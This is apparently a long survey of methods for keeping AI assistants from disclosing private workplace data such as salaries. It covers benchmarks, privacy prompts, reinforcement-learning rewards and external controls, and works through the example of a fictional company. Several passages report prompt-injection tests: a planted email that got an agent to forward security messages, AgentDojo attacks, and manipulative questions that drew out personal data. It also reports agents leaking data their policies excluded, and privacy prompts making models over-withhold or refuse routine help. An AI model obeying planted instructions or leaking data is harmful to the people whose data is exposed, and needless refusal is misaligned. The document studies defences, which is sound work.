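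A second AI judge is only a partial check on the scores. When Goel and Gurevych rescored their results with a model from a different family, the two judges agreed on 99.8% of leaks, but both could be making the same mistakes. Close agreement with two human annotators on a tenth of the benchmark is better evidence that the scores are accurate.

Scores also depend on how a leak is defined. In CIMemories, the judge counts a fact as leaked only if the message states it in full. A letter saying that an employee "has been having treatment" would not count as revealing his diagnosis, even if the recipient could easily guess it. This rule makes the scores more consistent, but it also misses disclosures that people would care about.

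Most of these tests also don't score what the agent reads. CI-Work instructs the agent to look through all the available sources, so opening a record it did not need cannot lower its score. The score would be the same whether the agent opened one salary record or all 600, although European data protection law also covers reading the records.

None of these tests would catch Ostrey's analyst, because neither answer she receives contains the newcomer's salary. A test would have to score the two answers together to catch her.

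## Tests of instructions and training that change the model's behaviour

A company can try to change how an assistant judges whether to disclose something by giving it instructions or by training it. The model reads instructions before each task, so Ostrey could rewrite them in an afternoon. Training changes the model's numerical weights, which takes more work and is harder to undo. In both cases the model still decides what to write, and no separate program catches its mistakes.

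### General instructions to protect privacy

The simplest control is a sentence telling the agent to withhold sensitive information. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5 such an instruction in CI-Work, their benchmark of office messages. They also tried a longer prompt that told the model to consider the sender's and recipient's roles and then decide whether each piece of information was appropriate to share.

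| Instruction to GPT-5 | Violation | Leakage | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Withhold sensitive information | 21.3% | 9.0% | 81.0% |
| Reason about roles and each item | 22.1% | 9.0% | 84.9% |

Both prompts made the messages much less useful. Each scenario had four sensitive items and four essential ones. With the general prompt, GPT-5 withheld about 9 more sensitive items per 100 messages, but it also left out about 48 more essential ones. With the prompt about roles, it withheld as many sensitive items and left out about 33 more essential ones, so that prompt is the better of the two. The prompts' violation rates differed by one scenario in 125.

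Mireshghallah and colleagues found a more extreme effect in CIMemories, their test of stored memories. Models with a privacy prompt tended to share everything or nothing instead of deciding case by case. An HR assistant that reacted this way might refuse to help with a payslip in one conversation and reveal the whole pay record in another.

Some newer models respond better to privacy prompts. Tamber and colleagues ran models on the 200 test scenarios in PrivacyAlign, with and without a privacy prompt. They called a message clean if it leaked no sensitive information and included everything the task needed.

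| Model | Leaks, without and with the prompt | Omissions, without and with | Clean, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3%, 14.5% | 18.3%, 17.5% | 63.2%, 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1%, 22.8% | 10.8%, 16.5% | 57.9%, 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4%, 30.3% | 36.1%, 32.6% | 37.3%, 47.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0%, 62.9% | 49.4%, 50.4% | 18.9%, 17.3% |

The reminder prompt cut GPT-5.5's leaks by more than a third without causing more omissions, though the model still leaked in one message in seven. It also reduced Claude Opus 4.7's leaks but increased its omissions. It had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. A reminder probably helps most when a model can already recognise what is private.

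In PiSAs, a benchmark of agents shared by several users, Gupta and colleagues gave eight models the strongest of their privacy instructions. When a single agent could see everything, the models still used between 19.3% (GPT-6 Astra) and 49.5% (Kimi-K2.5) of the facts they should have left out. These rates are high partly because a fact counts if it appears in any of three runs.

The instruction to protect privacy seems to fail mainly when a private fact looks useful. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never used personal facts that had nothing to do with the task (0.2%). But it passed on 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant but that the policy excluded, and 35.7% of the private details attached to useful facts. For instance, an agent scheduling a meeting needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she has a medical appointment.

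Violations fell substantially when Gupta and colleagues marked the private facts and also supplied versions without the private details. Ostrey could do this for columns in its payroll database. It would be much harder for emails and interview notes, because someone would first have to find the private details.

### Instructions to examine each disclosure

A more demanding prompt makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The prompt about roles in CI-Work came from *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025). Lan's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), gives the full wording. The model first describes the task and its context, then classifies each personal detail as necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate to share, and gives a reason.

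On PrivacyLens, this prompt cut leakage by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 37.3% to 25.3%. The model's helpfulness, which an AI judge scored from 0 to 3, fell from 2.84 to 2.72. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar reduction in leakage, but its helpfulness fell further, from 2.75 to 2.31.

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a stricter prompt called PrivacyChecker. It makes the model describe each flow of information using the five parameters of contextual integrity, then decide whether to allow or withhold it and give a reason. A company can add its own guidelines, such as keeping phone numbers private. On PrivacyLens, leakage fell from 33.1% to 8.3% for GPT-4o and from 36.1% to 7.3% for DeepSeek-R1.

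Microsoft also connected OpenAI's o3 to working tools such as Gmail and Notion, and compared PrivacyChecker with a general instruction to be discreet.

| Test | General instruction | PrivacyChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scenarios, two tools | 17.4% | 7.3% |
| Working tools, two tools | 24.3% | 6.7% |
| Fixed scenarios, three tools | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Working tools, three tools | 28.6% | 16.7% |

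These are some of the best results for any prompt, although leakage more than doubled when the task involved a third tool. PrivacyLens favours a strict checker because its scenarios are built around disclosures that are wrong. Microsoft reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 could still complete their tasks, but a test with more borderline disclosures would better show whether the checker also blocks legitimate ones.

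Sometimes the model lacks the facts it needs to judge a disclosure. Yi et al. (2025), in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, used models' explanations of their decisions to identify and clarify what was unclear. This raised precision (the share of positive verdicts that were right) by up to 13.3% and recall (the share of true cases the model identified) by up to 22.3%. It also made the results less sensitive to prompt wording.

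For Ostrey, this suggests that the assistant should ask the payroll officer which correction she is working on when her request doesn't make it clear. This would help with vague requests but not dishonest ones.

### Rewarding a model for sharing the right facts

Reinforcement learning is a way to train a model by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring attempts more likely. Lan and colleagues used it to teach models which facts to share. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* sets out the steps:

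1. GPT-4 invents short situations that vary in setting, subject area and transmission principle. The three principles are confidentiality, proportionality and consent.
2. GPT-4 turns each situation into a request, mixing facts the task requires with facts the agent should not share. It also picks out keywords from both kinds, which the model in training does not see labelled.
3. The model reasons about the request and writes several different answers.
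4. A simple program scores each answer by looking for the keywords.
5. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for that request, and adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely.

If an answer lacks the required reasoning or answer section, it scores −1. Otherwise its reward is

*R* = (required keywords included ÷ all required keywords) − (restricted keywords included ÷ all restricted keywords).

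Suppose Ostrey's assistant writes to an employee about her pay rise, and the task has four required keywords and four restricted ones. A message with every required keyword and no restricted one scores 1. If the assistant leaves out the reason for the rise and includes a colleague's salary, it scores 3/4 − 1/4, or 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a message with all eight keywords (4/4 − 4/4). The reward discourages both extremes that Mireshghallah and colleagues saw with privacy prompts.

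The formula treats every restricted fact as equally harmful, and the penalty for each shrinks as the list grows. If there were ten restricted keywords, a sentence with one required keyword and one restricted keyword would gain 0.25 and lose only 0.10. The model would score higher by including the sentence, even if the restricted fact was a colleague's salary. A keyword search also misses paraphrases. Lan accepts that the reward is coarse, but points out that it is simple and easy to audit.

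The training set had only 590 examples. On 73 test examples from the same source, the share of answers with every required keyword and no restricted one rose from 29.7% to 48.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 24.5% to 73.4% for Mistral-7B. Microsoft reports results on PrivacyLens, which tests whether the improvement carries over to longer tasks the models had not trained on.

| Model | Leakage: original, reasoning prompt, trained | Helpfulness: original, reasoning prompt, trained |
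|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9%, 28.8%, 31.1% | 1.78, 1.17, 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3%, 44.8%, 33.7% | 1.99, 2.13, 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2%, 21.3%, 18.5% | 1.05, 1.29, 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9%, 42.8%, 33.9% | 2.37, 2.27, 2.30 |

The benefit of adding training to a prompt was clearest in Mistral-7B. The reasoning prompt reduced leakage but made the model much less helpful. Training kept most of that reduction and restored the model's helpfulness. Llama-3.1-8B did not leak less after training, but it had leaked little to begin with, possibly because it was the least helpful of the four models.

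These are small models, and they still leaked in about a third of cases or did little for the user. The results are good evidence that training on invented examples can teach some discretion, but much weaker evidence of how far it would improve the best current models.

### Training on people's judgements

Tamber and colleagues trained models on 1,150 of the PrivacyAlign scenarios. They used people's written judgements of the two messages in each scenario rather than a keyword list, which cannot capture why somebody objects to a disclosure.

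During training, the model writes four new messages for a scenario, and a judge model compares every pair. The judge first reads people's opinions of the two older messages, including what they considered a leak or an omission. It treats these opinions only as guidance, since people can disagree or miss things.

The judge gives each comparison a score from −2 to +2, and a message's reward is its average score against the other three. The judge compares each pair in both orders, so a message gains nothing from coming first. A message less than half the average length of the two older ones loses up to 4 points, which stops a model from earning a high reward by saying almost nothing.

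The judge is a copy of the same model before training, so any improvement comes from people's judgements and the training method, not from a stronger model's answers.

Tamber and colleagues compared this method with the keyword reward from Lan and colleagues. They also tried a separate reward model, which learned people's preferences in advance and did not read their comments on each scenario. Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, gave these results without a privacy prompt:

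| Training | Leaks | Omissions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Keyword reward | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Separate reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge that reads people's comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

When trained with the keyword reward or the separate reward model, Nemotron leaked less partly because it left out more of the information the task needed. Tamber and colleagues had not trained the separate reward model to predict omissions, because people had marked too few of them. Training with the judge that read people's written reasons halved the leaks without adding omissions, so those reasons were probably worth collecting.

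Tamber and colleagues describe the trained model as within a few points of some frontier models. This is true of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote clean messages 37.3% of the time without a privacy prompt. But GPT-5.5 did so 63.2% of the time, almost twice the trained model's rate. GPT-5.5 was also one of the two judges that scored the final results, so its own score may be somewhat too high.

### Why the trained model did badly in PiSAs

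Models trained in this way also improved on PrivacyLens and CIMemories, but the result in PiSAs was much worse. Gupta and colleagues found that a PrivacyAlign version of a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model used 76.2% of the facts it should have left out, compared with 24.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gathered only 75.1% of the facts it needed, while GPT-5.6 Sol gathered 97.0%.

Gupta and colleagues think the model's small size is probably the cause. This is plausible, because small models leak much more often before training. Untrained Nemotron leaked in 56.1% of PrivacyAlign scenarios, compared with 23.3% for GPT-5.5. A model that has trouble following a long record or a set of decision rules may also be unable to apply any discretion it has learned.

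However, the comparison does not include the same model before training, so it cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of training. The training may have helped, since the untrained model might have done even worse.

In PrivacyAlign, a privacy prompt cut the trained model's leak rate from 28.6% to 17.8%, but in PiSAs the same model's violation rate stayed above 76% however strong the privacy instruction was. Model size doesn't explain this difference either. The model had learned to write messages to other people, while PiSAs counts the facts that an agent collects before making a decision, so the model may not have applied this training to PiSAs. Researchers could test both explanations by running the untrained model on PiSAs and training a larger model on the same data.

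For now, a company should not replace a strong general model with a small one just because the small one has had privacy training.

### Answers that depend on the requester's role

The methods so far teach a model whether to share a fact. *Contextual Candour* (October 2026) also addresses how much detail to give each requester. Its method, graduated disclosure, lets the model read a whole record and trains it to give fuller answers to requesters with more senior roles.

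The researchers built a set of invented company records with eight layers, from public information to board decisions. An intern may receive layer 1, a business analyst layers 1 to 3, a department manager layers 1 to 6, and an executive all eight. Suppose Ostrey used the same layers for its annual pay review, and the record contained these facts:

| Layer | Fact | Analyst | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|
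| 1. Public | The review takes place every April | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Summary | The average rise is 3% | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Detailed | The average rise in sales is 4% | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Operational | The rises in sales cost £84,000 | No | Yes |
| 7. Confidential | Dana Wells's salary rises from £48,000 to £53,000 | No | Yes |
| 8. Highly confidential | The board may close the Leeds sales office | No | Yes |

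If the analyst asks what is happening to pay in sales, a good answer is that sales staff will get an average rise of 4%, compared with 3% across the company. The executive could also learn the cost, Dana Wells's new salary and the possible closure. A system that can only answer in full or refuse would tell the analyst too much or nothing.

### The routing reward and the leak penalty

The routing reward measures how much of an answer comes from layers the requester may see. An AI judge estimates the shares of the answer that belong to layers 1–2, layers 3–5 and layers 6–8. The formula then divides each share equally among the layers in its group. If *M*ₐ is the total for permitted layers and *M*ᵤ the total for the others,

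routing reward = α*M*ₐ − β*M*ᵤ,

where α and β are positive numbers and α is larger. Take α = 2 and β = 1 as an illustration. Half of the good answer to the analyst comes from layer 2 and half from layer 3. The formula spreads the second half over layers 3, 4 and 5, and the analyst may see only layer 3. So *M*ₐ is 1/2 + 1/6, or 2/3, and the reward is 2 × 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.0.

Suppose a bad answer draws 70% of its content from layers 1 and 2 and 30% from Dana Wells's salary. Its reward is 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, slightly more than the good answer's reward. The groups are too broad for the routing reward to protect a single salary.

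The leak penalty deals with this by checking specific facts. For each fact the requester may not receive, another AI judge decides whether the answer reveals it. The judge gives its confidence *c*, and also classifies the leak as exact, a paraphrase or an approximation, which sets a severity *m*. The penalty for one fact is

*b* × [ρ*c* + (1 − ρ)*m*], plus an extra charge if the fact is personal information,

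where *b* sets the size of the penalty and ρ the balance between confidence and severity. Suppose *b* is 1, ρ is 0.5, the judge's confidence is 0.9, an exact leak has severity 1, and the extra charge is 0.5. The bad answer's penalty is then 0.45 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 1.45, and its total falls from 1.1 to −0.35. If the assistant wrote that Dana Wells will earn "a little over fifty thousand", and an approximation had severity 0.4, the penalty would still be 1.15. The keyword reward would miss this answer altogether.

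The reward counts the most serious leaks in full and any further leaks for less. Its other parts set a suitable length and amount of numerical detail for each role, so that the model doesn't give everyone the same cautious answer.

### How well graduated disclosure worked

The researchers counted a disclosure as appropriate if it was factually correct and revealed nothing restricted to roles above the requester's. They trained three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and compared them with four simpler methods. The ranges below cover the three models.

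| Method | Appropriate answers, company records | Appropriate answers, clinical notes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 17.6–50.8% | 35.7–43.0% |
| Trained gate that answers or refuses | 28.5–39.7% | 37.0–39.3% |
| Training on example answers | 42.8–43.1% | 20.6–40.6% |
| Example answers and a policy prompt | 14.0–16.8% | 6.7–34.7% |
| Graduated disclosure | 78.1–90.3% | 53.1–85.9% |

Graduated disclosure gave appropriate answers 53% to 90% of the time overall, against 7% to 51% for the other methods. The gate did badly because it only decided whether to answer, and an ordinary model then replied in full to any request it let through. *Contextual Candour* also reports that neither prompting stronger models nor filtering answers afterwards closed the gap.

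The best model, Qwen-2.5-14B, leaked in 6.3% of answers about company records. The rate rose to 31.2% without the penalty for leaks. It rose almost as much without the rewards for matching detail to the role, and the model then gave everyone answers of about 50 to 60 words.

These averages include requesters who are allowed to see everything, so answers to them cannot leak. A quarter of the tests on company records involve such requesters, so Qwen's leak rate for everyone else was about 8.4% (6.3% ÷ 0.75). On clinical notes, Llama-3.1-8B leaked in 38.4% of all answers. Since a third of those requesters were entitled to the whole record, its rate for the rest was about 58%. Many of the leaks that remained after training on clinical notes were approximations instead of exact facts, but even an approximate salary may be too much to reveal.

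### Roles and policies that have to be fixed in advance

Graduated disclosure assumes that another system has already verified the requester's role. This is a reasonable assumption for Ostrey's chat system, which does verify roles. But knowing a requester's role does not establish why they want the data, so the method would still let the payroll officer look up her neighbour's pay.

The tested roles also form a single hierarchy, in which everyone can see everything that the people below them can see, and sometimes more. Ostrey's staff don't fit this pattern, because the payroll officer needs exact salaries but not the board's plans, and a manager needs salaries only for her own team. *Contextual Candour* acknowledges that many real policies overlap in this way and that the researchers did not test them.

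The researchers also wrote the records so that nobody could infer a higher layer from a lower one. This kept the test clear but excluded inferences like the one Ostrey's analyst draws from two averages.

The policy also has to be known when the model is trained. If Ostrey created a new role, or a country gave employees a new right to pay information, the model would keep following the old policy until the company retrained it. A policy in the prompt is easier to change, but prompts alone performed much worse in these tests. A sensible compromise would be to train the model to follow whatever disclosure policy it receives, and to keep the current policy in its prompt.

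### Unforeseen cases and the lack of a guarantee

Learned judgement is most useful for requests that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. For example, Ostrey's formal rule would block disclosing an employee's salary to her bank for a mortgage, even at her request. A model with a reasonable sense of what people expect can recognise that the request is harmless, ask her to confirm it and send only the figure the bank needs.

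Training carries over to new situations to some extent. The 590 invented examples improved three of the four models on PrivacyLens, and the PrivacyAlign models improved on two benchmarks outside their training. The poor result in PiSAs shows that a company cannot rely on this when the task changes.

Later training can also undo what a model has learned. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning (further training) for a harmless purpose can make a model worse at telling necessary disclosures from inappropriate ones. Ostrey might train its assistant to write friendlier letters and, without noticing, make it more likely to disclose data it should withhold. Ostrey should repeat its privacy tests whenever it changes the model, even if the change has nothing to do with privacy.

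Passing those tests would still leave a good deal of doubt about how often the model leaks. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that leaks on 1.5% of similar requests, or 15 in every 1,000, would therefore have about a 5% chance of passing all 200 tests. To rule out a leak rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, Ostrey would need about 3,000 tests without a leak, and they would have to resemble the requests its staff really make.

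This is a strong objection to relying on the model alone to protect salaries, since narrow tools can often keep that data away from the model. It is weaker against using learned judgement to word answers and to handle requests where a mistake would do little harm, because fixed rules give guarantees only for the cases they cover.

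## Tests of filters and policy checks placed outside the model

A control outside the model can still prevent a disclosure when the model misjudges a request. Ostrey could put one before the assistant fetches a record, before the model sees the record, before a tool call runs, or before a message goes out. Early controls keep protected data away from the model, while later ones have more information because they can examine what the assistant is about to send.

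### Permissions that follow the requester

With delegated access, an agent works with the permissions of the person asking. This mostly relies on OAuth, a protocol that lets one application act on a person's behalf in another. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) explains that an agent can exchange the user's token for a new one that records the chain of delegation. With some kinds of token, any holder can narrow the permissions but nobody can widen them. If Ostrey's assistant passed part of a job to another agent using such a token, that agent could have fewer rights than the assistant but not more.

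This control refuses the curious employee and serves the payroll officer and the manager, as long as the database lets those two open the records they need. The two requests for averages still need a separate tool, and that tool alone can't stop the analyst's subtraction.

Delegated access can't stop the payroll officer from looking up her neighbour. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that confirming a user's identity does not authorise a particular action, because an agent can exceed the purpose for which a genuine user delegated her authority.

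### Credentials limited to one task

Most OAuth tokens are too coarse to express a purpose. In an example from *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a token can allow an agent to make transfers, but it can't allow only a transfer of $100 to Bob. A proposed standard would let tokens carry such details, but each call would then need its own approval. *Beyond OAuth* instead proposes authorising the whole task at once and having ordinary code check each call against that task.

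*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested a simpler version. For each task, the researchers listed the permitted actions and resources, and the model could not change the list. The service checked every call against the list before running it, and told the agent about any refusal so that it could try something else. In one set of checks, which covered valid use, overreach and misuse of stolen tokens, all eight cases gave the expected result. This shows that the code works, but it doesn't show that a system can work out the right list from a request.

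At Ostrey, a correction ticket for an employee, Omar, could produce a credential that gives access to his pay record and expires when the ticket closes. The payroll officer would have no ticket for her neighbour, so she could not look him up. Task credentials therefore give the correct result for the first three requests, if the company records its corrections and pay reviews. They can also cover the average by sex, through the averages tool. For the analyst, the program that issues credentials would have to keep a record that she had already received one average.

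Payslip corrections are routine enough for a fixed template. A request such as "help me prepare for Thursday's meeting with Omar" is much harder, because someone has to decide which records it covers. Logs are useful when the purpose is uncertain. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for company AI systems, checks the business purpose of each document search and logs a reason for every decision to allow, deny or redact.

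### Channels with several readers

South noted that agents have no standard way to use only the permissions that everyone in a channel shares. The rule itself is simple. Suppose a manager, a payroll officer and Leah, who is on the manager's team, share a channel with the assistant, and each may see these items:

- Manager: {Leah's salary, Omar's salary, sales budget, review timetable}
- Payroll officer: {Leah's salary, Omar's salary, bank details, review timetable}
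- Leah: {Leah's salary, review timetable}

If only the manager and the officer are present, the assistant may use what their sets have in common:

Manager ∩ Officer = {Leah's salary, Omar's salary, review timetable}.

When Leah joins, Omar's salary drops out:

Manager ∩ Officer ∩ Leah = {Leah's salary, review timetable}.

Another reader can only shrink the set. A contractor who may see nothing but the timetable would reduce it to the timetable.

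Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, argue that systems should make this check before any content reaches the model. If Alice asks for a draft reply to Bob, the assistant may use only documents that both of them can open, and if Bob copied in Charlie, Charlie's permissions count too. When a useful document fails the check, the assistant asks Alice for consent to use it if she will review the draft, and leaves it out if the message will be sent automatically. Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, recommends giving the agent a credential that covers only the shared permissions, so that it never fetches the salary. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, but the argument is sound.

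The audience rule correctly stops the manager from having her team's salaries posted in a shared channel. For Ostrey's other requests, it gives the same results as delegated access. It would let the assistant mention Leah's salary in front of the other two, who are both allowed to see it, even if she would rather not discuss it there. The company also has to decide whether to count people who join the channel later and can read old messages as part of the audience.

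Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to training. A person may use a model trained on company documents only if she is allowed to read all of them. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on company data, includes a first version of this rule. If Ostrey trained its assistant on the payroll, only the few people allowed to read the payroll could use it.

Assistants that remember earlier conversations need a similar check on their memories. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) gives the condition as

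V(C) ⊆ Aud(F),

where V(C) is everyone who can see the current conversation and Aud(F) is the audience for the remembered fact. If the manager privately tells the assistant that she plans to raise Leah's pay, that plan can't surface in a channel that includes Leah. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) also keeps the audience label attached when the system summarises or rewrites a memory. This is better than giving each user a separate memory, because the assistant can still remind Leah in private of something it heard in a group she belonged to.

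### Passing on only the fields a task needs

A requester may be entitled to one part of a record but not the rest. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by splitting a personal agent into two models. One, the minimiser, checks whether the user's task requires each field. The other receives only the required fields and exchanges messages with the outside party, such as a restaurant. The minimiser never receives the outside party's messages, so they can't influence its selection. If the outside party requests more data, the agent can refer the request to the user.

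The researchers tested AirGapAgent with 20 invented people, each with 26 fields of personal data, and eight tasks, including booking a table and visiting a doctor. An ordinary agent built on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld. A single manipulative question from the other party cut this to 45%. AirGapAgent protected 97% against the same question, with a small loss of usefulness, so the design helps mainly when the other party is manipulative.

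For a payslip correction at Ostrey, a minimiser could pass on the salary and tax code while withholding sick leave and performance ratings. For the pay review, it could pass on the team's salaries and little else. But AirGapAgent assumes that the person who sets the task is also the person whose data needs protecting. The curious employee's task is to find out what his colleague earns, so a minimiser that filtered only by what the task needed would pass on the colleague's salary. Ostrey must therefore check whether the person asking is entitled to the data before minimising it.

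A minimiser can help with the average by sex by removing names before another program calculates it. Minimisation gives no grounds for withholding either of the analyst's averages, since each one requires the team's salaries.

The test used data in neat fields, and emails and interview notes would be harder to divide. The minimiser is also a language model, so it can still choose the wrong fields even though the two models are strictly separated.

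### Policies written for each task

Deleting an email may be right when the task is to clear out junk and wrong when the task is to summarise an inbox. Fixed rules for tools therefore tend to be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, have a language model write a new policy for each task and ordinary code enforce it. Their system, Conseca, works in three steps:

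1. The policy model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and facts the developer trusts, such as staff names and email addresses. It doesn't see the contents of emails.
2. It writes a policy for each tool, stating whether the agent may use it, what the inputs must look like, and why.
3. When the agent proposes a call, the code either runs it or refuses and returns the reason.

In one example, Alice asks an agent to answer her urgent work emails. The policy allows emails only from Alice, to addresses at her workplace, with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids deleting anything. For Omar's payslip, a similar policy could let the assistant read only Omar's record and reply only to the payroll officer.

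Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks with files and emails, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 under Conseca, 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none under a fixed policy that banned all changes.

To test safety, the researchers planted an email that asked the agent to forward messages about security flaws. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when its task was only to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The small loss of usefulness is encouraging, but one planted email is weak evidence about safety.

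The policy can only be as good as the model's understanding of the company's norms. The model also can't plan for actions that depend on text it hasn't seen, as when a user asks the agent to do whatever her manager's email says. A company can have someone approve each policy in advance, but at Ostrey the approver should not be the requester.

Conseca could handle the payroll officer and the manager correctly, including by banning posts to shared channels. It would refuse the curious employee if Ostrey's pay rules were among the trusted facts. It could allow the average by sex through a tool that enforces a minimum group size. It would probably allow both of the analyst's averages if she asked for them separately, because it creates a new policy for each task without taking earlier answers into account.

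### Following a salary from query to email

Information-flow tracking applies labels like Denning's to data throughout an agent's run. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent system built at Microsoft that uses this method. A label can be the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is labelled with only the people who may read both.

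Suppose Leah reports an error in Omar's payslip on his behalf. The payroll officer asks the assistant to correct it and to email Leah and Omar when it is done.

1. The database returns Omar's salary, £41,000, with the label {Omar, his manager, payroll officer}.
2. The assistant's working text, which all staff could have read until now, takes on the same label.
3. The assistant drafts an email saying that Omar's payslip now shows the correct salary of £41,000. The draft inherits the label.
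4. Before the email tool runs, ordinary code checks whether every recipient is in the label. The recipients are {Omar, Leah}, and Leah is not in it, so the code blocks the email.

With only these steps, the code would also block an email saying only "the payslip is fixed", because it would inherit the same label. FIDES avoids this by storing restricted data in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name, such as *salary_1*. The model can then send Leah an email saying the correction is done. If it includes *salary_1*, the email inherits the label and the code blocks it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the same kind of separation in another system, CaMeL.

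When the assistant needs to know something about the hidden data, FIDES can query an isolated model that has no tools and restrict its answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. The policy can allow the release of such an answer more readily than free text because it carries less information. This is suitable for "Is the correction complete?" but not for "Does Omar earn more than £50,000?", because even a yes or no to that question discloses something about his salary.

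FIDES can check both tool calls and replies to the user, but by default it checks only tool calls. Ostrey would need to check replies too, because a salary shown in the chat has already been disclosed. The labels would then block answers to the curious employee, allow answers to the payroll officer and the manager, and keep salaries out of shared channels. Like Denning's labels, they can't stop the officer from looking up her neighbour's salary.

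Averages raise the same problem as in Denning's model, because an exception that releases the average by sex would also release both of the analyst's averages. Costa and colleagues say that a policy could also take account of earlier actions in the run. A limit of one average per run would stop the analyst if she made both requests in one run, but not if she made the second a month later.

### How many tasks survive the checks

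Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and a set of attacks that plant instructions in the data. With policies on, none of the attacks truly succeeded, whereas 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent without policies. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
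|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, far fewer than the 84% the ordinary agent completed without policies but more than the 42% it completed with them. FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 percentage points to 16 with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, so part of the drop in completion came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables.

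These results are only indirect evidence about salaries. The attacks came from outsiders, and in the test FIDES hid data because it was untrusted, not because it was confidential. Nobody has yet shown in this benchmark how many ordinary leaks the system prevents, or how many tasks fail when it hides confidential data.

Several later designs deal with exceptions to the labels. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a record carries the label of the person it is about, and that person can consent to sending it to a particular destination. An Ostrey employee could consent to having her salary sent to her bank for a mortgage, and nobody would need to write a rule about banks. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), the system decides separately for each recipient whether it can pass a value on as it is or must sanitise it first. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) accepts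 that strict labels can block legitimate work, but argues that a policy must authorise every exception. It also suggests labels that estimate how much an output reveals about its source, which could help with averages.

*Flowsh* (2026), a command-line environment for agents, lets data leave only if every recipient is authorised to read it. It also describes a looser option that lets data go to unauthorised readers if no attacker could have influenced the decision to send it. The looser option would offer little protection on Ostrey's requests, which involve no attacker.

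### Filters on the finished message

The simplest output filters search for patterns, such as the format of a national insurance number. Salaries have no distinctive format, so at a pump company £41,000 could be a salary or the price of a pump. Bhatt and colleagues add that these filters have no information about what each recipient may see. A filter that blocked every salary would correctly withhold salaries from the curious employee but wrongly withhold them from the payroll officer and the manager. It would not detect a problem with either kind of average.

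*ARBITER* (2025) uses a language model to check requests and answers against rules based on the requester's role, and reports 85% accuracy on invented roles and documents. If Ostrey's requests were similar, about 150 of every 1,000 decisions would be wrong. That is far too many for the payroll, which an ordinary access rule would protect better.

PrivacyChecker, the strict prompt from Microsoft, can also run as a separate check on a drafted message. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, set out its steps, which would work as follows if Ostrey's assistant drafted an email to Leah about her pay rise:

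1. List each flow of information, with its five parameters. One flow tells Leah her own new salary, and another tells her what Omar earns.
2. Judge each flow and give a reason. Leah may receive her own salary, but not Omar's.
3. Apply any company guidelines, such as a ban on giving colleagues' salaries as comparisons.
4. Write the final message, leaving out or generalising whatever failed the check.

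Wang and colleagues report that PrivacyChecker cut leakage by more than 75% across diverse models. Their results on PrivacyLens are less uniform, as five of the eight models show:

| Model | Leak rate without | Leak rate with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | 75% |
| GPT-4.5 | 29.4% | 9.6% | 68% |
| o1 | 27.2% | 11.6% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 39.8% | 24.2% | 39% |

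Only DeepSeek-R1 clearly passed 75%. GPT-4o's reduction was 74.8% before rounding, and its helpfulness score fell from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3.

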